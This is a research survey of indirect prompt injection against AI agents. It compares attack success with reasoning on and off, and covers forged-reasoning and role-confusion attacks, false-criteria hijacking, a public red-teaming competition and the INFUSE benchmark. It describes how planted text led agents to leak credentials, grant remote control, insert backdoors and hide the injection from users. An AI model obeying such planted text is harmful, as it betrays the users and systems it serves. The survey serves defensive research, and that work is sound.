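For Qwen3-8B across the four suites, V fell from 0.91 with thinking off to 0.62 with thinking on (95% confidence interval for the fall, 0.22 to 0.38), so the share of variance settled after reading rose from 9% to 38%. With thinking off, the agent behaved almost like the first case in the example. In banking states where the recorded agent had followed the injection, new continuations followed it 97% of the time on average, compared with 6% in other banking states. Thinking raised the share of states with mixed outcomes from 7% to 28%.

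The two modes' different randomness settings changed V by only 0.01, too little to explain the extra variation. Jia and colleagues also cut the thinking agent's reasoning short in states with mixed outcomes and let the agent continue four times from each cut. In banking, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variance remaining at reading, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. The reasoning therefore affected what the agent did next, rather than just justifying a choice already made.

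However, the reasoning text did not always show what the agent would do. In one banking episode, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. By halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, and it also did so in all four continuations from that point.

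Thinking affected V most when the injection was hardest to tell from a real request. In banking, thinking lowered V by 0.25 under AgentDojo's default attack, which is written to look like a message from the user. Under an attack that openly tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, V fell by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. The agent reasoned for about as long under both attacks. Jia and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more when the injected request and the real one both appear to come from the user, but they have not tested this directly.

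A lower read-time share does not mean an agent is safer. Thinking also lowered V for Nemotron, from 0.53 to 0.30, while making it far easier to hijack. The measure shows when the outcome is settled, but why reasoning makes hijacking more or less likely needs a separate explanation.

### Why one run per case can mislead

If an agent follows an injection with probability p from some state, two runs from that state disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all states and using the definition of V gives

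probability of disagreement = 2(1 − V)ȳ(1 − ȳ).

For Nemotron with thinking on, V was 0.30 and ȳ was 0.51, so two runs disagreed about 35% of the time, the highest rate in the study. Qwen3-8B's runs disagreed in 32% of travel cases with thinking on and 5% with it off. Gemini was unreliable in both modes, with disagreement rates of 19% with thinking on and 23% with it off.

Many of these differences cancel out when averaged over a whole set of cases, so the overall attack success rate typically varied by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points from one run to the next. A single run per case would easily be enough to detect the 45-point increase for Nemotron, but it could give a badly wrong estimate of a small effect. For Qwen3-8B in the travel suite, a quarter of single-run comparisons would have shown less than half of the true fall.

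Single runs are even worse for identifying which cases are dangerous. A researcher could instead run each case several times and take the majority result. For a 90% chance of identifying the more likely outcome, they would need 3 to 11 runs per case for Qwen3-8B with thinking on in banking, Slack and travel, and 17 for Nemotron. Thinking can also change which cases are dangerous. The probabilities for individual states with thinking off and on had a correlation of only 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the randomness settings changed.

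### Did reasoning help Qwen-Flash carry out attacks?

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* reports a large effect in the opposite direction from the Qwen3 results. It tests Qwen-Flash, a commercial model from the same family, with thinking off and on against four kinds of attack. One is AgentDojo's default injection in ordinary language, and the other three also imitate the formatting that separates the speakers in a conversation. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate with thinking off, then on.

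| Attack | Workspace | Travel | Slack | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 11.7% → 15.6% | 27.1% → 44.3% | 46.7% → 71.4% | 33.3% → 66.0% |
| Single template | 39.6% → 53.3% | 77.1% → 86.4% | 90.5% → 84.8% | 57.6% → 79.9% |
| ChatInject | 27.9% → 33.1% | 29.3% → 68.6% | 23.8% → 81.9% | 42.4% → 80.6% |
| Phantom | 55.8% → 67.5% | 87.1% → 98.6% | 100% → 96.2% | 75.7% → 91.7% |

Success rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, including all four with plain language. The two falls were small and started from rates of at least 90%. The plain-language increase in Workspace is small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger increases in the other suites.

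Judging by the Slack results, thinking probably made the agent more likely to adopt the attacker's goals, although the paper attributes the increases to better execution, with no gain in detection. ChatInject succeeded 81.9% of the time with thinking on and 23.8% with it off, so the thinking agent must have adopted the attacker's goal at least 81.9% of the time. If only execution had changed, the non-thinking agent would have adopted the goal just as often but completed it in at most 29% of those cases (23.8 divided by 81.9). Yet the same non-thinking agent completed every Slack goal when the attack was Phantom, so it was able to carry them out.

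In banking, too, Phantom succeeded against the non-thinking agent 75.7% of the time. The plain-language attack's success rate could therefore have risen to 66.0% even if the agent got no better at moving money or changing a password.

One weakness of this argument is that Phantom may make the attacker's goals easier to complete as well as easier to adopt. An agent that drops the user's task has only the attacker's goal left to work on. In Workspace, with no added defence, Qwen-Flash completed the user's task in 56% of cases under the plain-language attack but only 14% under Phantom.

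Thinking might also have helped the agent reach the planted text, since each run was a complete episode and didn't start from the moment of reading. This could explain only part of the increase in banking. Phantom succeeded against the non-thinking agent in 75.7% of cases, so that agent must have read the injection at least that often. Even if the thinking agent read it every time, that alone would raise the plain-language rate from 33% to at most 44%.

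The results support the claim that reasoning did not improve detection enough to protect the agent, but they do not show that better execution was the main reason for the increase. In Slack, they suggest that reasoning made diversion more common.

### Anthropic's paired tests

Anthropic has published comparisons of several Claude models with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before responding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers four settings. The tool-use test uses attacks that people devised in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. For coding and computer use, an automated attacker from Gray Swan revises its injections over up to 200 attempts. In the browser test, Anthropic's own attacker has ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios. The rates below were measured without added safeguards and are again given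 with thinking off first, then on.

| Setting | Claude model | ASR, one attempt | ASR, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Opus 4.6 | – | 14.8% → 21.7% (100 attempts) |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.7% → 0.3% | 17.5% → 10.0% (200) |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% → 18.3% | 87.5% → 70.0% (200) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 20.0% → 17.8% | 85.7% → 78.6% (200) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | 35.4% → 28.0% | 85.7% → 78.6% (200) |
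| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% → 41.8% | 92.9% → 92.9% (200) |
| Browser use | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% → 0.3% | 2.8% → 2.1% (10) |
| Browser use | Opus 4.5 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 16.2% → 18.8% (10) |
| Browser use | Sonnet 4.5 | 16.2% → 20.5% | 49.4% → 54.2% (10) |

In coding, the attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in either mode, so that test cannot show an effect of thinking.

The tool-use result surprised Anthropic, which wrote that extended thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust. It could not investigate the cause because Gray Swan kept the scenarios and the model's responses private. Anthropic said it had no evidence of a systematic problem, since thinking did not make Opus 4.6 more vulnerable in the other tests. The table supports this for Opus 4.6, but thinking did not make the earlier models more robust in every test. It raised the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet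 4.5 in the browser, and more than doubled it for Sonnet 4.5 in computer use at one attempt.

Some of these differences rest on very few cases. The tool-use test had 19 scenarios, so its 6.9-point increase is equivalent to little more than one scenario going from never failing to always failing. In computer use, every rate at 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests only 14 goals. The fall from 85.7% to 78.6% would then reflect a change in a single goal. The coding rates at 200 attempts are multiples of one fortieth, so the fall from 17.5% to 10.0% for Opus 4.5 was probably from seven goals to four, out of 40.

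The effect of thinking also reversed for one model when the attacker changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an earlier version of the computer-use test, in which thinking halved the attack success rate on a single attempt against Sonnet 4.5, from 28.4% to 14.2%. Anthropic and Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker because the earlier one never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking on. Against the new attacker, thinking raised the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 19.0% to 41.8%. The new attacker was therefore less successful than the old one when Sonnet 4.5 was not thinking, but almost three times as successful when it was. It may have found injections that work particularly well on reasoning models, since it was built to succeed against them.

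### Why the sign changes

Turning thinking on can make the same attack more or less successful, depending on the model. In AgentDojo's banking suite, it doubled the default injection's success rate against Qwen-Flash but lowered it from 60% to 38% against Qwen3-8B.

A difference in scoring is unlikely to account for this. With thinking off, about 71% of Qwen3-8B's harmful banking runs also passed AgentDojo's check for completing the attacker's whole goal, which implies an attack success rate of about 42% under that stricter check. Even if the agent had completed every goal it started on with thinking on, the strict rate would have been 38%, still lower than with thinking off.

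The models' training may explain the difference. McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that extra inference-time compute protects a model more when its training data resembles the attacked data. A model that cannot follow instructions properly on manipulated data will not benefit from more time to think about its safety rules.

The experiment used three related models that read images and had different amounts of training on manipulated pictures. The attacker put text in an image and altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. In some runs, the prompt told the model to ignore text in the image. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the attacker's text. For the model with the most training on manipulated pictures, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 after 300 rounds of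 pixel adjustment. It made almost no difference for the model with moderate training, and it made the model with no such training easier to attack. In a separate test on a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, longer reasoning helped little until McDonald and colleagues retrained the part that processes images.

Altered pixels are a very different threat from a planted sentence, so this is only indirect evidence about agents. But Zaremba and colleagues list similar conditions for text. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule if the model can separate data from instructions and knows a rule that covers the situation. Their arithmetic prompts and Wu and colleagues' prompts told the models which text to ignore. An injection that poses as the user undermines the first condition, and a model that mistakes it for a real request may reason carefully about how to carry it out. A direct test would train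 two copies of one agent, include examples of planted instructions in only one copy's training, and run both with thinking on and off.

The effect of thinking also depends on the attack, as the reversal for Sonnet 4.5 shows. Changing only the attack's wording did not reverse the effect for Qwen3-8B. In banking, thinking lowered the success rate of all three attacks that Jia and colleagues tried, by 22 points for the one that poses as the user and by 7 points for each of the others. These attacks were static, while the one that reversed the result for Sonnet 4.5 came from an adaptive attacker, which may send different injections to the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model. The comparison then measures how well each version withstands attacks developed against it, which is closer to what a real attacker would do but no longer holds the attack fixed.

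Task difficulty should also matter, since reasoning can help more when the attacker's goal is hard to carry out. The clearest example is the multiply-by-seven attack, which could not work without some reasoning. In AgentDojo, difficulty does not seem to determine whether reasoning raises or lowers attack success. With the same plain-language attack, thinking lowered success against Qwen3-8B in all four suites and raised it against Qwen-Flash in all four. However, most AgentDojo goals take only a few actions, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that need dozens.

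The last possible explanation is the definition of success, but it can't fully explain the increases for Nemotron and Gemini. Jia and colleagues counted partial success, so those agents became more likely to take at least one harmful action, not just to finish an attack they had started. But even one harmful action requires choosing the right tool and copying the attacker's details correctly, which a weak model such as Nemotron might manage only with reasoning. Scoring the same runs for any attempt at the attacker's goal, for a first harmful action and for full completion would show which of these stages reasoning affects.

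## Experiments that plant false reasoning in what the model reads

Jia and colleagues' replays showed that an agent's decision can form while it reasons, so an attacker might gain by supplying some of the reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by writing into the reasoning of three open-weight models. They asked 50 questions whose answers nearly always include a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and began the model's reasoning with a sentence giving a reason to leave that item out. This reduced the share of answers containing the item from over 99% to between 7 and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason. Some of the planted reasons were absurd, such as a hatred of humans. When asked why the item was missing, the models mentioned the absurd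 reason in only 1 to 18% of cases, and usually made up another explanation.

An outsider can't normally write in a model's reasoning section. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same kind of sentence in the user's message, and the models treated it as a request from the user. An attacker would therefore need text that arrives in a message or web page but passes for the model's own reasoning.

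### Role confusion

The tags that mark roles in a prompt also mark the model's own reasoning, and developers train models to act on the conclusions of that reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models identify the source of text mainly by its style, even when the tag indicates a different source, and calls this role confusion. If this is right, a model will act on text that imitates its reasoning as if it had reached those conclusions itself.

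To test this, they gave OpenAI models a command line and a workspace containing a file of simulated credentials, then asked them to summarize a web page. They made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version contained a plain injection, a fake user request to upload the file to an outside server. The other added a paragraph of forged reasoning, written by another model in the target's style, that concluded the upload was allowed. The plain injection succeeded in 0 to 2% of cases for every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, for which the rate was 26%. With the forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% for every model.

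These rates count attempts to upload the file, whether or not it arrived. The request already included instructions for finding and sending the file, so the forged paragraph probably made the model more likely to be diverted but did little to help it carry out the upload.

Forged reasoning also worked as a jailbreak. When Ye and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests undisguised, six OpenAI models each complied with at most 4% of them. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models, and to over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

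The style of the forged reasoning mattered far more than the quality of its argument. Reasoning that justified compliance with something irrelevant, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. When another model rewrote the forged paragraphs in ordinary prose but kept their arguments, average success fell from 61% to 10%. In a more detailed test, turning the clipped, note-like phrasing into standard sentences cut success from 61% to 26%, and replacing the phrase "The user" cut it to 42%. Ye and colleagues report these last figures for gpt-oss-20b, against which the attack succeeded over 80% of the time in their main test, so the size of each fall is more informative than the starting rate.

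### Is role confusion the cause?

Ye and colleagues also looked for role confusion inside the models. They put identical passages of web text inside each kind of tag, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded each token. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. If h is the internal activity at a token, the probe estimates

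P(reasoning | h),

the probability that the token is inside reasoning tags. They call this score CoTness, after "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. The style of the text alone produced the internal pattern that the probe had learned from tags. In the jailbreak tests, forged reasoning scored an average of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. Attack success rose with the score, from 9% in the lowest-scoring group of attempts to 90% in the highest.

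A similar probe, which measures how much the model treats text as the user's, predicted whether ordinary injections would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command fixed and varied only the text around it, for example by stating that the command came from the user or from a tool. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

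These are correlations, and a change in style might raise both the probe's score and the attack's success without one causing the other. Mogford's *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable* reproduced the main pattern with 16 harmful questions on the same model, but found that the score no longer predicted success when style was held fixed. Mogford then tried to change the model's internal activity without changing the text. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction had little effect on compliance. Pushing it along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had little effect, so the method was probably too weak to settle the question. Swapping in all the activity from the rewritten passages cut success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it by as much.

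One of the paper's authors, posting as charlescye, replied that the probe measures role confusion but does not control it. In the agent experiment, the command stayed the same, and any hidden cause would have to respond both to real tags and to false statements about the speaker. Charlescye argued that such a cause would amount to role perception, but conceded that the forged-reasoning experiment is "more fuzzy" because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

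A later blog post, *steering role confusion*, provides more direct evidence about ordinary injections. It recorded gpt-oss-20b's activity on the same command labelled as coming from the user and as coming from a tool, then used the difference to alter the model's activity. Pushing a tool-labelled command towards "user" raised attack success from almost 0 to nearly 80%, and pushing a user-labelled command towards "tool" cut success to almost 0. The experiment did not try the same with reasoning. There is therefore good evidence, from one model, that perceived role affects whether the model obeys a fake user request. The style of forged reasoning clearly matters too, but the explanation of why, in terms of what happens inside the model, is unproven.

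### The same objective in different voices

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested forged reasoning on two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, in an isolated network of simulated machines. Each agent had to summarise a business document that contained an injection. One injected goal was to give an outside server control of the agent's machine, so that the server could read secrets stored there. The other was to add a backdoor to a software project and upload the altered code.

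Illendula and colleagues expressed each goal in three voices. The first was an ordinary instruction, presented as a security exercise. For the other two, they openly asked each model to carry out the instruction and recorded its reasoning. They tested every version with and without tags marking it as reasoning, 50 times each, and read every transcript to check whether the agent had completed the whole goal.

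| Voice of the planted text | Reasoning tags | MiniMax-M2.5, remote control | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, remote control | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | Yes | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax's reasoning | No | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | Yes | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | No | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary instruction | Yes or no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

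The ordinary instruction failed in all 400 runs, while tagged text written in MiniMax's style hijacked MiniMax up to half the time. GLM-5.2 was much more resistant. Planted reasoning in its style led it to give an outsider control of its machine in 8 of 50 runs, but never to plant the backdoor.

Some of the advantage of a model's own voice may come from the content of the recorded reasoning. That reasoning included the target's own plan for reaching the goal, so it may have filled gaps that the ordinary instruction left open. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that this effect could be confounded with the effect of style. A cleaner test would write the same plan in several voices. The zero success rate for ordinary instructions also depends on their wording, and a better-written request might have succeeded sometimes.

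The effect of tags is easier to interpret because the text inside them stayed the same. Removing the tags cut success against MiniMax from 42% to 8% for remote control and from 50% to 10% for the backdoor. Style alone therefore rarely worked against this model, although Ye and colleagues' forgeries worked on OpenAI's models without tags. Illendula and colleagues separately tested whether short, generic pieces of false reasoning could get models to reveal customer records. Tags raised success from 3.8% to 13.4% against GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference against Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (11.8% without tags and 10.6% with them).

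Reasoning tags that contain almost no text also have mixed effects. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), the source of one of the attacks used on Qwen-Flash, added one word of agreement, inside reasoning tags, to an injection that already imitated the conversation's formatting. On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate rose from 54.8% to 66.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20.3% to 24.8% for GLM-4.5, but fell from 51.4% to 48.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

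In Illendula and colleagues' tests, forged reasoning was also harder to notice for users who read only the model's final reply. When the planted text was MiniMax's own reasoning with tags, MiniMax's final reply did not mention it in about 70% of runs, including runs where the attack failed. When the planted text was the ordinary instruction with tags, the reply left it out in 2% of runs.

### Changing the criteria and leaving the task alone

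False reasoning can also corrupt a task that the user did request. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, asked models to label emails as spam or not, comments as toxic or not, and film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could only add text to the end of the item, and used it to state false criteria for the label, apply them to the item and reach the wrong answer. For example, the attacker might define spam as email that contains a link, so that a spam email without one would count as legitimate.

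An attacker model found suitable criteria by listing reasons for the correct labels of many examples, grouping similar reasons and choosing ones that the item in question did not satisfy. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed a label that the target model had got right without the attack. With no added defence, attacks succeeded in 78 to 93% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 94 to 96% for Gemma-3-27B, depending on the task.

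False criteria alone succeeded between 35% and 62% of the time across the two models, and adding the reasoning made the attack much stronger. But the versions with reasoning were almost four times as long and also stated the wrong label, so a model might have copied the label without following the argument. Some of the effect did depend on the argument. When Liu and colleagues kept the same template but chose criteria at random, success against Qwen3-4B fell from 78% to 42% on reviews, though only from 93% to 90% on spam.

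The models still followed the user's other instructions, so the user would get a properly formatted but wrong answer. In one set of tests, the user also gave an instruction that was easy to check, such as to answer in a particular format. Gemma complied 98% of the time under the criteria attack, compared with at most 49% under six ordinary injections.

Defences that look for a change of task may therefore miss this attack. Liu and colleagues tested two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to ignore instructions in data. Under StruQ, the criteria attack still succeeded in 47 to 59% of cases, more than any ordinary injection they tried. Under SecAlign, it succeeded on 15% of toxic comments, 23% of reviews and 55% of spam emails, though one ordinary injection reached 85% on spam.

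*AdversarialCoT* (2026) describes a related attack on systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker plants one document that imitates the target's reasoning, and revises it after seeing the target's responses. The attack misled advanced reasoning models, but the experiments did not separate the effect of the false reasoning from the effect of getting the model to retrieve the document. Like the labelling attack, it changes an answer, so the results provide less evidence about whether an agent would carry out a long series of harmful actions.

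### Are reasoning models more exposed?

Forged-reasoning experiments can show that reasoning-like text causes a model to act, because the plain and forged versions contain the same request, but they can't show that the ability to reason makes a model easier to attack overall. Ye and colleagues ran all their OpenAI models at the highest reasoning setting, so they have no results for those models with reasoning off to compare.

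Models without a separate reasoning stage are vulnerable too. In additional tests by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning succeeded as a jailbreak 84% of the time against Kimi-K2-Instruct, whose prompt format has no reasoning tags. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found that reworded forgeries succeeded 98 to 100% of the time against GPT models, including GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They succeeded 44% of the time against the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The paper explains the gap by saying that more competent models follow well-worded forgeries more faithfully. That is plausible, but three models are too few to separate competence from differences in training.

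Measuring uplift would require giving the same model plain and forged injections with thinking on and off. Thinking might give a forged conclusion more influence, or help the model detect that it didn't write the passage. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. These models still seem to rely on style, rejecting passages that don't read like their own reasoning. The author posting as charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks also makes models rely less on their real reasoning. If so, a model's written reasoning would become a poorer guide to what it will do.

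## Comparisons across many models: benchmarks, competitions and developers' reports

Comparing many models can show whether agents become easier or harder to hijack as models improve. It isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching thinking on and off in one model, because the models also differ in many other ways. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that more capable models were often easier to hijack. By 2026 the link between capability and vulnerability was weak, and several of the most capable models were among the hardest to hijack.

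### Early evidence that stronger models were more vulnerable

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the winning tasks tested prompt injection. The prompt asked the model to copy or capitalise some sentences and ignore any instructions in them, but one of the sentences gave a new instruction or asked a question. Mid-sized models were the most resistant. The largest models were more likely to respond to the sentence than to copy it.

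This attack required no planning, so the result applies only to diversion. It also predates most of the training developers now use to make models ignore planted instructions.

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar pattern among agents tested on AgentDojo, but they attributed it to weaker models often failing at both the attacker's goals and the user's.

Neither result implies that the pattern is permanent, since training can make large models harder to divert and gains in completion eventually run out.

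### The public competition of 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

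The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email, edited code, or operated a computer through screenshots. In each scenario, participants could write in one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew the exact action required. They could also see the agent's response and revise their attack, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. Real attackers seldom have this much information, though they may be able to attack an agent over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

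Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including early experiments that participants never submitted for judging, so a low rate does not mean that an agent was safe. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

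In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final message also hid it from the user, and this requirement widened the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the judge in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's message passed in 24% of such cases, so its attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the competition's measure, but about eight times as vulnerable if only harmful actions are counted.

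### Capability and model family

Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but with only 13 models, the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong tendency for more capable models to be safer, no tendency, or a weak tendency in the opposite direction.

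Models with similar capability scores could differ in how often attacks succeeded against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both got about 85% of the science questions right, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training determined its robustness more than its capability did.

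That conclusion is plausible, but the competition did not vary training. The conclusion rests on the large differences that remain after accounting for one measure of capability, a science exam. That exam is a poor measure of how well a hijacked agent can carry out several steps with tools, which is the skill an attacker needs from it.

The competition also provides little evidence about reasoning. The organisers turned thinking off for all but three models, to be fair to models without a thinking mode. The three exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the most robust.

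### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two more. Success rates were much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once. They ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. The rate was 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

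How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit weaknesses common to all the models, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. The scenarios may also explain part of the difference. The attacks on Opus 4.5 came only from the minority of scenarios in which somebody had broken it, and any model may be easiest to hijack in those. A fairer test would compare attacks from different source models within the same scenario.

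The asymmetry affects any benchmark built from past successful attacks. People developed 344 of the selected attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Opus 4.5. A robust model's score on such a set mostly measures its resistance to attacks developed on weaker models, so it can look safer than it would against people who targeted it directly.

One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Otherwise, the type of attack mattered less than the model. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, forged reasoning had the highest average success rate, at 4.3%, but most others averaged between 3% and 4%.

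In the reruns, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without thinking. The set of attacks should have put Kimi K2 Thinking at a disadvantage, because it included 211 that had beaten that model in the competition and none selected for beating the other. However, Kimi K2 Thinking is a separate release with its own training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

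### INFUSE: longer tasks and two definitions of success

The competition tested short episodes that began in the middle of a conversation, whereas *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on whole tasks. The agents had a command line and 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a program. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 56 attacks and planted them in file names, configuration files, program output and other places an agent would look. Of the 41,824 attacked runs they collected from 19 models, 26,220 had no added defence.

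GPT-4o-mini judged whether the injection in each run had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and code checked for concrete results, such as a leaked file or an altered password. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the code. The table gives results without added defences for eight of the models.

| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | ASR, judge | ASR, code |
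|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the judge's ASR and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It was −0.28, close to the competition's. But their plot of this relationship leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the three best models at the users' tasks.

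The relationship between capability and attack success depends on the scoring method. When capability is measured as the share of user tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, its correlation with ASR across the 18 models with this figure is 0.07 using the judge's scores and 0.46 using the code's. This is consistent with better agents being about as easy to influence as weaker ones but completing more of the attacks. For the two weakest models in the table, the rate of concrete harm scored by the code was about half the rate of influence scored by the judge. For GPT-5, the two rates were almost equal.

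This evidence is suggestive at best. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the second correlation falls to 0.34. The code also found more successful attacks on GPT-5.4 than the judge did, so its successes are not a subset of the judge's. People who reviewed a sample of the runs agreed only moderately with the judge, which tended to miss hijackings.

The newer GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 by 14 points on the judge's score but by only six on the code-based score. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's task. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

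Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR according to the judge, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the model as robust. A spending limit cut its runs short, so it may have stopped before reaching the injection or finishing the attack. The number of attacked runs also ranged from 94 to 1,977 per model, so the models did not all face the same mix of attacks.

### The agent around the model

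Part of the apparent difference between models comes from the software that runs them. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in their simple command-line agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, with the same model, task and attack. Only 22% succeeded again, though some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent too. But the share that succeeded again ranged from 9% for GPT-5-Nano to 36% for Gemini 3 Flash, so one model's advantage over another may not hold in a different product.

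The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. Adding explicit instructions to resist injections reduced the average ASR of five models from 58.2% to 14.3% on a selection of tasks and attacks that were especially likely to succeed. This 44-point drop is larger than the gap between the most and least vulnerable of the 19 models in the main test, although the selected attacks left more room for the ASR to fall.

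Across models, agents that took more steps on ordinary tasks were more vulnerable to injections, with a correlation of about 0.5. But for a given model, attacks were no more likely to succeed on longer runs. The correlation may therefore come from other differences between models that take many steps and those that take few, rather than from longer runs giving an injection more chances.

A study can avoid some of these problems by changing one factor at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method for isolating single variables, based on a study of 14 models. Because an adaptive attacker may change the text of its attacks, a study must instead fix the attacker's method and number of attempts. No such design can isolate the effect of capability across companies, because models such as Gemini and Claude differ in training as well as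 ability.

### How developers report robustness

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The attack success rates in these cards depend on four choices: the surface (the kind of work the agent does and the software it uses), the number of attempts, whether the attacks are static or adaptive, and whether safeguards outside the model are switched on. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic varies all four.

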